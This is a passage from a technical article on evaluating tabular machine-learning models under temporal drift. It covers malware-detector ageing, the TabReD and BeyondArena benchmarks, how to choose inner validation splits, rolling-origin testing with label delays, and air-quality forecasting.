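Some of this loss occurred because the models had relied on recording patterns that no longer held. When Campos and colleagues blanked out 11 medication columns in the 2015 data, all five standard models improved, and XGBoost's F1 rose from 0.149 to 0.181. But lower mortality also reduces the scores by itself. XGBoost's PR-AUC fell from 0.198 in stable years to 0.138 in 2015. The PR-AUC of random guessing is about equal to the death rate, which fell from roughly 0.10 to 0.042 over the same period. XGBoost therefore went from twice the guessing level to more than three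 times, so its lower PR-AUC is little evidence that it had become worse at ranking patients.

The exact order of the standard models in 2015 is also uncertain. A second table in the paper lists TabICL's F1 that year as 0.166 instead of 0.109, which puts it ahead of XGBoost. Drift-Resilient TabPFN leads in both tables.

The registry also shows how missing labels can distort the last years of a record. Among about 2,600 patients followed from 2013, it lists 218 deaths within two years. It lists 71 for patients followed from 2014 and none for those followed from 2015, because the record ended before later deaths could be included. Recent loans pose the same problem. If a tester counts them all as repaid, a model that correctly predicted later defaults will appear to raise false alarms.

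### Malware and its authors

In security, some of the drift is deliberate. Once detectors recognise a malicious app, its author has a reason to disguise it. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that unrealistic tests had inflated published detection scores, some as high as 0.99. They tested this on 129,000 Android apps from three years. In an extended version, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and set out three rules for a fair test:

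1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. In each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a model can separate them by Android version.
3. The share of malware in the test data must match the share in real use, about 10% for Android apps in those years.

The third rule can matter as much as the first. Drebin, a linear classifier, was trained on data with 90% malware. Its F1 was 0.39 on later apps with a realistic share of malware, but 0.80 on apps from the same years with 90% malware. The classifier was the same in both tests, but the second had fewer harmless apps that it could mistake for malware.

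To summarise performance over N test months, Kan and colleagues take the area under the monthly F1 curve, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ ½ (F1 in month k + F1 in month k + 1), for k = 1 to N − 1

In random cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 of 0.85, and DeepDrebin, a neural network with the same inputs, had 0.84. When both were trained only on apps from 2014, their AUTs over the next 48 months were 0.50 and 0.49. Monthly retraining on all newly labeled apps raised these to 0.79 and 0.82.

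Cross-validation had training data from all five years, so time alone may not explain the whole gap. But Drebin's scores also fell while its training set stayed fixed. Its average F1 was 0.75 in the first three months and 0.31 in months 25 to 27. It recovered to 0.55 in months 43 to 45, then dropped to 0.14 in the last three months. The measured loss therefore depends on when the test ends. Neural networks seemed to age more slowly in the original study, but this advantage disappeared over four years.

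Other kinds of malware changed less. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files had 0.97, although that test lasted only ten weeks.

Two successors extend the Android record to 2025. In the first, *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million apps. They trained LightGBM on apps from 2013 and 2014, held out the last month of each year to test it on apps from the same period, and never retrained it.

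| LightGBM | Held-out months of 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Malware missed | 1.7% | 51% | 64% |
| Harmless apps flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| ROC AUC | 0.996 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The share of malware in this dataset varies from year to year, which can change F1 even if the detector stays the same. But the share of malware the detector missed does not depend on that mix, and it rose from 1.7% to 64%. False alarms became rarer, so the detector failed mainly by missing new malware.

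Haque and colleagues ran the same kind of test on an older malware collection, API Graph, training on data from 2012 and testing on data up to 2018. LightGBM's AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.96, but the share of malware it missed rose from 22% to 45%. The model still scored most malware above most harmless apps, but many of the new malicious apps scored too low to trigger an alarm. A lower alarm threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

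Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 apps for the second successor, *McNdroid*, and trained detectors only on those from 2013. XGBoost, using features such as an app's permissions and code, had an F1 of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.39 on those from 2016–2017 and 0.32 on those from 2018–2025. Its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.85 and stayed there. They also found that harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malicious ones, so both ordinary software development and attackers contribute to the drift.

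### When selection or the model itself changes the data

AUC can fall just because the mix of people has changed, as in the earlier loan example. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that the C-statistic, a version of AUC for events that happen over time, fell from 0.863 to 0.838 for women and from 0.845 to 0.814 for men as predictions started later in the follow-up period. Calibration hardly changed. The C-statistic probably fell because many high-risk people had already had the event and left the group, so those who remained were more alike.

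A model can also change the outcomes it predicts. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that calibration may drift faster in hospitals as clinicians adapt to a model's output, but does not measure this effect.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. Its model correctly gives 100 of them a 40% risk of a complication and the other 900 a 5% risk. If doctors do nothing, 40 patients in the first group and 45 in the second will have the complication, and the model's AUC is 0.70. Now suppose the doctors use these predictions to treat the 100 high-risk patients, which halves their risk. The treatment prevents 20 complications in that group and leaves 20. The model then appears to have overestimated the group's risk by a factor of two, and its AUC drops to 0.61.

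If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new model will predict a 20% risk for such patients. That is correct as long as doctors keep treating them. If doctors stop because of the lower figure, the risk returns to 40%. The hospital can tell this effect from real drift only if it records which patients it treated because of the model.

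## Do tests on later data change which model comes out best?

If drift lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, testing on randomly split data would still show which model is best. Checking whether some models lose more than others requires tabular datasets with timestamps, and Rubachev and colleagues found few of those in their audit of 100 benchmark datasets. Tabzilla, a widely used collection, has 12 datasets that call for a temporal split, but none of them has timestamps. A 2022 collection by Grinsztajn and colleagues has 22 that call for one, and 5 of those have timestamps. Even when timestamps exist, researchers have often split the data at random.

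The audited datasets also look little like the tables companies work with. Twenty-five contain data that are not naturally tabular (some are images flattened into rows of numbers), and 13 are synthetic or of unknown origin. Most have fewer than 60 features. California Housing, a common test for models that predict house prices, describes districts from the 1990 US census with eight features and has no dates. A bank that values homes may have hundreds of features for each home, and prices change while its model is in use.

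### Eight datasets from industry

Rubachev and colleagues responded with TabReD, a benchmark of eight tables with dates. Four come from competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website, and four from the production systems of a large technology company.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Rows used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sberbank Housing | Sale price of a Moscow property | 387 | 20,000 |
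| Homesite Insurance | Whether a customer buys a home insurance policy | 296 | 224,000 |
| Ecom Offers | Whether a shopper redeems a discount | 119 | 106,000 |
| Home Credit Default | Whether a borrower defaults | 696 | 381,000 of 1.5 million |
| Cooking Time | How long a restaurant takes to prepare an order | 195 | 228,000 of 10.6 million |
| Delivery ETA | How long a grocery delivery takes | 225 | 224,000 of 6.9 million |
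| Maps Routing | Travel time by car | 1,026 | 192,000 of 8.8 million |
| Weather | Temperature | 98 | 605,000 of 6.0 million |

The median TabReD dataset has 261 features, compared with 10 to 23 in the older benchmarks. For the company's tables, the researchers used the same features as the company's own models. For the Kaggle tables, they drew on competitors' published code and advice. They randomly sampled the largest tables to make tuning many models practical. They trained each model on the oldest rows, chose its settings on later ones and tested it on the newest.

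Drift differs across these datasets. Errors grew over the test period on Homesite Insurance and Sberbank Housing, while on Cooking Time they rose at certain times of day. TabReD contains no medical, scientific or social data, so its results may not carry over to settings such as hospitals.

### Results on the newest rows

The researchers tuned most models over 100 trials, trained each one with 15 random seeds and ranked the models on every dataset. Models could share a rank if their scores differed by less than the variation between seeds. The table shows the average ranks of some models and their scores on two of the datasets.

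| Model | Average rank | Ecom Offers (AUC, higher is better) | Weather (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of MLPs with numerical embeddings | 2.4 | 0.598 | 1.495 |
| XGBoost | 2.9 | 0.576 | 1.467 |
| LightGBM | 3.1 | 0.576 | 1.463 |
| CatBoost | 3.4 | 0.560 | 1.469 |
| Single MLP with numerical embeddings | 3.8 | 0.596 | 1.518 |
| Plain MLP | 5.0 | 0.602 | 1.547 |
| ModernNCA (retrieval-based) | 5.6 | 0.577 | 1.506 |
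| TabR (retrieval-based) | 6.0 | 0.594 | 1.467 |
| Random forest | 7.8 | 0.576 | 1.584 |
| Linear model | 8.8 | 0.567 | 1.768 |

Numerical embeddings turn each number into a list of values before the network processes it, which helps the network respond to small differences in the number. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks.

The ensemble's first place is not secure. It beat XGBoost on five datasets and lost on three. Each model's rank varied by about 1.5 places between datasets, so with only eight datasets, the half-place difference between the top two could easily be chance. The researchers also averaged several MLPs but not several XGBoost models. A single MLP with embeddings beat XGBoost on three datasets, lost on four and tied on one.

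Average ranks also don't show how much the choice of model matters. On Cooking Time, the worst model's error was only 1.6% higher than the best one's, but on Weather the linear model's error was 21% higher than LightGBM's. The plain MLP beat all three boosted-tree models on Ecom Offers by at least 0.025 in AUC, although no model scored far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Some techniques lost the advantage they had on older benchmarks. On an earlier benchmark of ten datasets, numerical embeddings, ensembling, retrieval, and longer training on artificially altered rows each improved on a plain MLP. On TabReD, only embeddings and ensembling still helped on average. The MLP with longer training had an average rank of 6.0, one place behind the plain MLP. Trompt, a more elaborate network that had beaten other neural networks on Grinsztajn and colleagues' datasets, also ranked behind the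 plain MLP, at 5.4.

Drift may have caused these reversals, but TabReD's many noisy and overlapping features may have contributed too. Isolating the effect of the split requires testing the same models on the same tables with both a random split and a time-based one.

### The same tables, shuffled and in order

Rubachev and colleagues tested this with four models: a plain MLP, an MLP with numerical embeddings, XGBoost and TabR. They cut three time windows from each TabReD table, and within each window the test rows came after the training rows. They also made three shuffled splits with the same numbers of training, validation and test rows. They trained every model 15 times on each split and averaged the results.

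XGBoost's lead over the MLPs was smaller on later data than on shuffled data for six of the eight datasets. TabR also looked better on shuffled data, where it beat the plain MLP on Cooking Time and Homesite Insurance and beat XGBoost on Weather. In the main TabReD results, which use later test rows, TabR was slightly behind the plain MLP on Cooking Time and Homesite Insurance and level with XGBoost on Weather. Both tests use the same features, so having many noisy features can't by itself explain why TabR did worse on later data.

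Scores generally varied more on later data, especially on Sberbank Housing, Delivery ETA and Ecom Offers. A narrow win on a single later period is therefore more doubtful than one on shuffled data, even though testing on later data is more realistic.

XGBoost's lead may shrink because it learns detailed rules that go out of date sooner than an MLP's. Or leakage may have inflated its lead on shuffled data, through near-copies such as two orders at the same restaurant on the same evening.

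To help tell these explanations apart, the researchers could also shuffle the rows but remove from training every row dated within a week of a test row. The models would still train on periods before and after each test row, but not on near-copies from the same evening. If XGBoost kept its larger lead, those near-copies could not be the reason for it.

The two kinds of split also used different validation data, which can change the settings that researchers choose. This matters most for retrieval-based models. Cai and Ye later made these models competitive again by changing only how they divided the older data.

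Three windows is also a small sample. The 15 training runs show how much a model's score depends on its random seed, but not how the model would do in another month. If two models are equally good in the long run, one of them will lead in all three windows a quarter of the time by chance, even if the windows are independent. The change in XGBoost's lead could also be due to chance. If its lead were equally likely to grow or shrink on each dataset, it would shrink on at least six of eight about 14% of the time. The sizes of the changes give further information, and the result is consistent with what is known about leakage, but it is modest evidence for a general rule about boosted trees.

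A later study, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), tested more models on TabReD, including TabM, a network that imitates an ensemble of MLPs with less computation. Models that combine many predictors again did well, even without adjustment for time. Most of the neural networks improved when an encoding of the date was added to their inputs, so missing information about time may explain part of their weakness in the original test.

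### A larger collection with foundation models

TabReD's main comparison did not include tabular foundation models, which have since come to lead the IID leaderboards. BeyondArena, the benchmark that *Beyond IID* introduced in June 2026, tests them alongside older methods on 142 datasets. Of these, 103 use random splits, 21 use temporal splits and 18 use grouped splits.

Its curators started with 1,128 datasets from 21 earlier benchmark studies and from public repositories. They rejected most because they were duplicates, didn't represent any real application, or weren't originally published for prediction. Many duplicates were hard to spot because people had uploaded the same data under a new name. The curators tried using AI agents for some of this work, but the agents invented missing details and judged poorly, so people made the final decisions. At least one of four curators reviewed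 each selected dataset, and two or more reviewed about half.

For each temporal dataset, the curators worked out how long a model would stay in use before its owner could retrain it with new labels, and made the test period that long. For a firm that retrains monthly, they might train on everything up to the end of May and test on June, then move the cut-off back a month and test on May. Most test periods were measured in days, averaging about 12 days, or in months, averaging about 4 months. The curators also removed features that would not have been available at prediction time.

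These periods are short compared with the years it took the Android malware detectors in the previous section to lose most of their accuracy. BeyondArena therefore measures how much drift reduces performance when a firm retrains its models regularly. A model that does well on it could still fail after three years without retraining.

The benchmark compares 11 models. Three are foundation models: TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT. The other eight, which the paper calls traditional, are a linear model, two kinds of random forest, three kinds of boosted trees, TabM, and RealMLP (an MLP with carefully chosen default settings). The researchers tested each traditional model in three ways: with its default settings, tuned by trying 25 random settings, and as an ensemble of the models from those trials. They used the foundation models as supplied, without tuning them to each dataset.

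Several people behind the benchmark helped build the models it tests. One is a co-author of both RealMLP and TabICLv2. Two are co-authors of TabPFN-2.6 and its successor TabPFN-3, and four work with Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN. The paper declares these ties. The data and code are public, so outsiders can check the results.

TabICLv2 had the best average rank on the datasets with random splits, but a tuned ensemble of RealMLPs was best on the temporal datasets. The foundation models came first on only a small fraction of the temporal datasets.

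However, the two groups contain different datasets, and BeyondArena tried random test splits only on two grouped datasets, not on its temporal ones. Unlike TabReD's paired comparison, its temporal results therefore can't show how the split itself affects the ranking.

The two benchmarks' results are also not independent, because seven of the 21 temporal datasets in BeyondArena come from TabReD. Researchers can evidently disagree about whether a dataset needs a temporal split. Rubachev and colleagues had seen errors grow over time on TabReD's eighth dataset, Homesite Insurance, but BeyondArena's curators treated it as an ordinary random-split task.

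### How much of the difference is size?

The temporal datasets in BeyondArena are much larger than the others. Twelve of the 21 (57%) have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with ten of the remaining 121 (8%). Current foundation models have trouble with tables that large, so they could do badly on the temporal datasets even if drift had no effect.

The researchers also ran TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT only on tables with up to 100,000 training rows. On larger tables, they gave both models the score of a random forest with default settings, one of the weakest methods in the benchmark. As a result, two of the three foundation models have substitute scores on more than half of the datasets in the overall temporal results.

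To separate time from size, the researchers fitted a regression to all 142 datasets, this time leaving out the substitute scores and adding TabPFN-3. For each dataset, they took the rank of the best foundation model among 28 entries, which include the tuned and ensembled versions of the traditional models. They then estimated how this rank depends on eight properties of the dataset:

rank = β₀ + β₁ × temporal + β₂ × large + … + error

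Each property is 1 if the dataset has it and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β₁ estimates how many places the best foundation model loses on a temporal dataset compared with a non-temporal dataset whose other properties are the same. A positive number means a worse rank.

| Property | Places lost, considered alone | Places lost, other properties held fixed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal split | 3.8 | 0.2 | −2.8 to 3.1 |
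| More than 100,000 training rows | 9.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| More than 100 columns | 2.4 | −0.6 | −2.3 to 1.1 |
| A column with more than 50 categories | 4.2 | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |

An effect of table size can look like an effect of time. Suppose a foundation model loses 8 places on every large table and none because of drift. Large tables make up 12 of the 21 temporal datasets and 10 of the 121 others, so the model loses an average of 8 × 12/21 ≈ 4.6 places on the temporal datasets and 8 × 10/121 ≈ 0.7 on the others. The difference is 3.9 places, almost exactly what the researchers found when they considered temporal splits alone.

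The conclusion held when they used only TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3, or when they measured the gap in performance instead of the rank. Grouped splits were the only other property with a clear effect.

Drift could still hurt foundation models. The interval for temporal splits runs from a gain of nearly three places to a loss of just over three, and a difference that large could easily separate the best model from a mediocre one. Only nine temporal datasets have 100,000 training rows or fewer, and four of those have fewer than 11,000 rows in total. The test also covers only the best foundation model on each dataset, so it doesn't show whether drift hurts boosted trees more than MLPs, as Rubachev and colleagues suspected.

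Other results in BeyondArena make it doubtful that RealMLP won on temporal data because it copes better with drift. The same tuned ensemble also came first across all 142 datasets, and on medium-sized tables, large tables and tables with many columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists it with an Elo rating of 1,474 on TabArena, an IID benchmark, compared with 1,404 for the best boosted-tree ensemble, a difference that corresponds to winning about 60% of the time. So of these two kinds of model, the one that leads on temporal data was already ahead in random tests.

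Within a single dataset, the winner can depend on which later period researchers test on. TabReD and BeyondArena both contain the competition data behind Ecom Offers. In TabReD, the plain MLP beat XGBoost on this data by 0.025 in AUC. BeyondArena used several cut-off dates and somewhat different features, and its tuned RealMLP ensemble had an AUC of 0.648, against 0.647 for its tuned XGBoost ensemble. Their scores varied between cut-off dates with a standard deviation of about 0.045. Much of that variation probably affects both models alike, since some periods are harder to predict, but a lead of 0.025 in one period is still weak evidence of which model will do better in the next.

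Together, the two benchmarks give good reason to test on later data. When Rubachev and colleagues changed only the split, the gaps between models changed, and in some cases so did their order. A difference between two leaderboards is much weaker evidence, because their datasets can differ in other ways too. The foundation models' poor temporal results in BeyondArena come mostly from large tables, and the retrieval-based models' poor results in TabReD may come partly from its many noisy features. Foundation models' poor overall results on temporal data are therefore not enough reason for a company with a small table to reject them.

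### Newer foundation models

The limit on table size has been rising. Prior Labs' report *TabPFN-3* (2026), on a model the company released in May, describes tests on 13 tables with 100,000 to one million training rows and up to 200 features. Four of them are regression tasks with temporal splits. On these, TabPFN-3 had the best overall score, ahead of TabICLv2 and boosted trees that the company tuned for eight hours.

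This appears to conflict with BeyondArena, where TabPFN-3 fell far behind on large datasets. The choice of rivals may explain part of the difference, since Prior Labs compared the model mainly with boosted trees and TabICLv2, whereas its strongest competitor on BeyondArena's large tables was RealMLP. The tables also differ. Four of BeyondArena's twelve large temporal tables have more than the 200 features in Prior Labs' own test, and one has 988. This may matter because TabPFN-3 compresses each row into a fixed-size summary before comparing rows, which Prior Labs acknowledge can lose information when a table has both many rows and many features.

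The company also varied the amount of training data, keeping the test rows fixed, on the four tables with at least a million training rows. Three of these tables have temporal splits. TabPFN-3 had the highest score at 100,000, 250,000, 500,000 and one million rows, so a large table is not always a problem for a foundation model. But four datasets chosen by the model's own maker are too few to overturn the results from BeyondArena's 22 large datasets.

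In September, the company released TabPFN-3.5 and ran its own tests of the model on BeyondArena. It came first overall and improved on TabPFN-3 in every category, including temporal data. Tuned MLP ensembles still led on the temporal and large datasets, though by less than before. On temporal datasets with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best older models. Prior Labs notes that the benchmark does not cleanly separate the effects of time and dataset size.

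The company compared TabPFN-3.5 with two other new foundation models, Google's TabFM and EXAONE-Tabular, on 116 of BeyondArena's smaller datasets. TabPFN-3.5 outperformed both on the temporal datasets. There were few of these and the margins of error are wide, so the result is weak evidence of how the three would rank on other temporal datasets.

Prior Labs had changed the synthetic tables it uses for training so that more of them imitate grouped data, where the test rows come from a new group. It reports no such change for temporal data. The improvement on later data therefore probably came from a generally stronger model, which fits the regression result that temporal tasks pose no large extra difficulty.

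For a table with a few tens of thousands of rows, the current leader on random tests is therefore also a strong candidate for predicting later data. With a million rows, a tuned ensemble of MLPs may still be more accurate, but it takes far longer to train. On TabArena, tuning and training the RealMLP ensemble took a median of 49 minutes per 1,000 training rows, compared with about two seconds for TabPFN-3.5. A firm that has to retrain every night might accept a slightly less accurate model if it trains fast enough to include yesterday's data.

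## How should the data before the cut-off date be divided?

After setting aside the newest rows for the final test, a researcher still has to divide the older rows into training and validation sets. In TabReD, Rubachev and colleagues divided them by date, using the rows just before the test period for validation. Cai and Ye later found that choosing the validation rows at random made the models better at predicting the future.

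Cai and Ye changed only the inner split and always tested on rows from after the cut-off date, so this does not contradict the case for temporal tests. The inner split only has to help produce a good model.

### Gains from a random inner split

Cai and Ye tested 11 kinds of model on TabReD's eight datasets and measured improvement as the percentage rise in AUC or fall in RMSE. Splitting the data before the cut-off date randomly, instead of using TabReD's split, improved results by 2.17% on average. A temporal split that Cai and Ye designed improved them by 2.18%, so TabReD's split did not give worse results simply because it was temporal.

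The inner split also affected which model came first. TabM had the best average rank (2.8) with the random inner split, and CatBoost had the best (2.1) with Cai and Ye's temporal one. Of the two retrieval-based models, ModernNCA came fourth with the random split and fifth with the temporal one, while TabR had an average rank of about 8 with both.

Random inner splits made the scores less stable, raising their standard deviation by about 154% on average, compared with 17% for Cai and Ye's temporal split. These figures are not quite comparable, because Cai and Ye pooled 15 training runs on each of three different random splits, so the 154% also reflects chance differences in which rows ended up in the validation set. A temporal split has fixed dates, so only the training runs vary. The increase with random splits also differed greatly between models. It was 616% for LightGBM and 456% for XGBoost,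 but less than 2% for three of the neural networks. Boosted trees usually score almost the same on every run, so a little extra variation is a large percentage increase for them.

The gains in accuracy were uneven too. The plain MLP gained 3.5% with Cai and Ye's temporal split, but more than half of that came from the Home Credit Default dataset, where its AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.55, or from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better.

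### Training lag and validation bias

TabReD's inner split has two weaknesses. It keeps the newest rows out of training, which leaves a time gap between the training and test data that Cai and Ye call the training lag. The validation rows are also closer in time to the training data than the test rows are, so validation can favor settings that work only shortly after the training period, which they call validation bias.

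To measure the two effects separately, they compared four inner splits using three models: an MLP with numerical embeddings, ModernNCA and TabM. The table shows a simplified timeline that divides the rows before the cut-off date into three blocks. The test rows come after the late block.

| Split | Early block | Middle block | Late block | Average gain over (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Training | Unused | Validation | 0.59% |
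| (b) | Unused | Training | Validation | 2.21% |
| (c) | Training | Validation | Unused | – |
| (d) | Validation | Training | Unused | 1.30% |

Splits (a) and (b) have the same validation rows, but (b) trains on rows closer in time to the test rows. This shorter training lag improved results by 1.62%. ModernNCA gained the most, 2.19%, perhaps because it predicts directly from stored training rows and benefits from having recent ones.

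Splits (a) and (c) have the same training rows, which are two blocks away from the test. The validation rows immediately follow the training rows in (c) but are one block away from them in (a), so (a) imitates the test better. Reducing the validation bias this way gained 0.59%.

Splits (b) and (d) train on the same middle block, but (d) validates on the rows before it instead of the rows after it. Performance was 0.91% worse with (d), which is less than the 1.62% gain from a shorter lag. Moving the newest rows from validation to training, and validating on the oldest rows instead, should therefore still improve performance on average.

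Cai and Ye use the oldest rows for validation and train on all later rows up to the cut-off date. The training lag is then zero, and the training data fall directly between the validation rows and the test rows.

### When drift is uneven

Validating on data from before the training period assumes that the data change about as much in the months before that period as in the months after it. Cai and Ye compared data from different dates and found that data the same length of time apart usually differed by similar amounts.

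The assumption failed most clearly on Sberbank Housing and Ecom Offers, where the number of rows per day varies most. Cai and Ye gave their validation sets equal numbers of rows, but the same number of rows can cover a few days in a busy period and months in a quiet one. On Ecom Offers, all three models did worse with split (d) than with split (a), so the harm from validating on older rows outweighed the benefit of the shorter lag. For example, the MLP's AUC was 0.577 with (a), 0.593 with (b) and 0.565 with (d).

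These two datasets also account for nearly all of the benefit of a shorter training lag. On Sberbank Housing, where the models predict property prices, the shorter lag cut ModernNCA's error by 14%. Across the other six datasets, the average gain calculated from the published scores is less than 0.05%, and on Weather all three models got slightly worse. The 1.62% average is therefore a poor estimate of how a shorter lag would affect results on any particular dataset.

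The assumption that data drift at an even rate also fails after an abrupt change. Suppose a lender has three years of data but tightened its lending rules a year ago. Settings that work well on the oldest loans may not suit the current ones. The lender would do better to choose settings using recent loans and then retrain the model on all its data.

Retraining on every row leaves no validation data, which is often needed to determine when to stop training neural networks and boosted trees. The lender would have to reuse the number of training steps that worked in the earlier runs. *Beyond IID* cites this problem as one reason why BeyondArena instead averages several models, each trained without a different part of the data. It also describes an earlier experiment in which five models did better than one under either approach, and retraining five models on all the data was mostly better than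 averaging five that had each missed some. How best to combine tuning, stopping and retraining is still an open question.

### Choosing a model and estimating its error

A random inner split can place near-copies of the validation rows in the training set, so the validation error may be far too low. Such a split can still identify the best model. Suppose three models will have errors of 10, 11 and 12 in use. Validation errors of 7, 8 and 9 would be much too low but would rank the models correctly, while errors of 10.6, 10.4 and 12.1 would be more accurate but would lead to choosing the second model instead of the first.

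In *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) measured how much such wrong choices increase forecast error. They used ten validation methods to choose among 50 forecasting models on each of 3,111 time series, then tested the chosen models on the last 30% of each series. The methods found the best model only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. But overall, the chosen models' errors were only 0.28% to 0.58% higher than those of the best models, so many of the 50 models must have been nearly as good as the best one. The increase in error was considerably larger on short series.

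BeyondArena provides a more direct test on tables. For temporal tasks, it usually cuts the older data into eight consecutive periods, leaves out each in turn for validation, and averages the eight resulting models. Seven of the eight train on the newest period, so little training lag remains. *Beyond IID* compares these inner splits, and the equivalent ones for grouped data, with random inner splits. It reports that both ranked the models in the same order (Kendall's tau 1.00), but that the non-i.i.d. splits gave better results in 100% of the comparisons. This percentage doesn't show how large the improvements were, and it combines temporal and grouped tasks.

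These results are compatible with Cai and Ye's. A random inner split did better than TabReD's temporal split, which kept the newest rows out of training. Temporal inner splits that included the newest rows in training did as well as random splits in Cai and Ye's experiments, and better in BeyondArena's. A sensible default is therefore to train on the newest labeled rows and choose settings on rows about as far from the training data as future cases will be.

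### Testing at several cut-off dates

A single test period may suit one model by chance, so rolling-origin evaluation repeats training and testing at several cut-off dates, called origins. BeyondArena uses this method for its outer temporal splits.

The training data can form an expanding or a sliding window. With an expanding window, a tester might train on January to June and test on July, then train on January to July and test on August. A sliding window drops the oldest month each time, so the model tested on August would be trained on February to July. An expanding window keeps more examples, which helps when the label is rare, while a sliding window helps when old examples are misleading. With an expanding window, scores may improve from one cut-off date to the next simply because the training set grows.

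Prequential testing applies the same idea to models that learn continuously. It tests the model on each new case or block of cases, then adds those cases to the training data.

BeyondArena uses blocked cross-validation for its inner temporal splits, leaving out one consecutive block at a time. It keeps most near-copies together because it does not shuffle the rows, but it often trains on data from after the test block. Rows on either side of a block's edge can still be almost identical, so a variant called hv-blocked cross-validation removes the training rows next to the test block.

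Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 methods of estimating a model's error on 62 real time series. They applied each method to the first 70% of a series, then checked the estimate against the model's actual error on the remaining 30%. Half of the series were stationary, meaning their average, their variance and the links between nearby values stayed constant over time.

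On the stationary series, ordinary random cross-validation had the best average rank. On the non-stationary series, it was among the worst, and tests on later data gave the most accurate estimates. The best method overall was to pick ten cut-off points at random and, for each one, train on the stretch before it and test on the stretch after it. Cross-validation generally made models look better than they were, while tests on later data made them look worse.

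The study covers only forecasts of a series' next value from its own past, and it assumes that the true value arrives immediately. Labels for many tabular models take weeks or months to arrive.

### A monthly schedule with a 30-day label delay

Suppose a phone company predicts whether a customer who complains will cancel within 30 days. Each row describes one complaint, and its label is final 30 days later. The company starts using a new model on the first of each month.

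On 1 June, the newest complaint with a complete label dates from 1 May. To choose settings, the company simulates a launch on 1 April, when it had complete labels only for complaints up to 1 March. It fits trial models on those complaints and compares the models on April's complaints. It then retrains with the best settings on every complaint up to 1 May and uses that model throughout June.

| Model in use from | Trial models use complaints up to | Settings chosen on | Final model uses complaints up to | Test month | Test labels complete |
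|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 1 March | April | 1 May | June | 30 July |
| 1 July | 31 March | May | 31 May | July | 30 August |
| 1 August | 1 May | June | 1 July | August | 30 September |

In the first row, the trial models skip the complaints from 2 to 31 March because the labels for those complaints were incomplete on 1 April. The final model can use them because their labels are complete by 1 June. Its newest training complaint is 31 days old on 1 June and 60 days old on 30 June. Even with monthly retraining, the model therefore predicts up to two months past its training data.

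A test on stored data can easily miss this delay. By the end of the year, every complaint from the summer has its label, and a tester who filters only by complaint date would train the June model on complaints up to 31 May. The company should instead store the date each label became complete and filter by that date. Features built from past labels, such as a shop's recent cancellation rate, need the same filter.

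Labels that arrive early can bias the training data. If a customer complains on 20 May and cancels on 23 May, the company knows the label at once. If the customer stays, the company can't be sure until 19 June. On 1 June, all the known labels for complaints after 1 May are therefore cancellations. Training on them would teach the model that recent complaints nearly always end in cancellation, so the company should leave out all complaints after 1 May.

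Prequential testing needs the same adjustment. A model that predicts a complaint's outcome on 10 June should not be trained on that outcome until 10 July.

### Does regular retraining change the winner?

García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, report a striking case from an air-quality station in Elche, Spain. They forecast daily levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across, one to seven days ahead. They compared XGBoost with SARIMA, a classical statistical model of trends and seasons, and with a persistence forecast, which repeats the latest measurement. To score a model, they compared its error with that of persistence:

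skill = 1 − (error of the model / error of persistence)

They first trained XGBoost a single time, on data from 2017–2022, and tested it on 2023. Its skill was between 0.23 and 0.30 at every distance, meaning its errors were 23% to 30% lower than those of persistence. They then ran a rolling-origin test with an expanding window and 47 monthly test periods from 2020 to 2023.

| Days ahead | XGBoost, single split | XGBoost, rolling origin | SARIMA, rolling origin |
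|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 to 0.30 | −0.19 | 0.03 |
| 5–7 | 0.23 to 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.14 | about 0.2 at 6 and 7 days |

One day ahead, XGBoost now did worse than repeating the latest value (persistence), and it failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 months. SARIMA beat XGBoost at all seven forecast distances.

The title overstates what the experiment can show. García Crespi and colleagues did not test SARIMA on the single split, so they cannot say whether it would have lost to XGBoost there. The order of XGBoost and persistence did reverse at some forecast distances, but this may have other causes. The single split tested only 2023, while the rolling test started in 2020. The first rolling models also had only three years of training data, and about half of the daily values for 2017 were missing.

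Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, followed this up with the same three kinds of model at 425 stations in Europe and 365 in the United States. They used the same test dates for models trained once and models retrained monthly. At 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones, the best-performing model under monthly retraining differed from the best under one-time training for at least four of the seven forecast distances.

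They also checked how often minor choices changed the winner. Moving the monthly retraining date by 15 days changed it at 4.9% of European stations, and moving the end of the single training period by one or three months changed it at 0.8%. The choice between training once and retraining monthly therefore mattered much more than the exact dates.

At Elche, however, the winner did not change. With a more complete record from the station, XGBoost beat persistence in one-day-ahead forecasts, with a skill of 0.13. When the researchers left out data to match the original study more closely, XGBoost again lost to persistence, but SARIMA did not regain its lead. The original result may therefore be largely due to missing data. The winner switched from XGBoost to persistence at fewer than 1% of European stations, and XGBoost won under both procedures at 55.5%.

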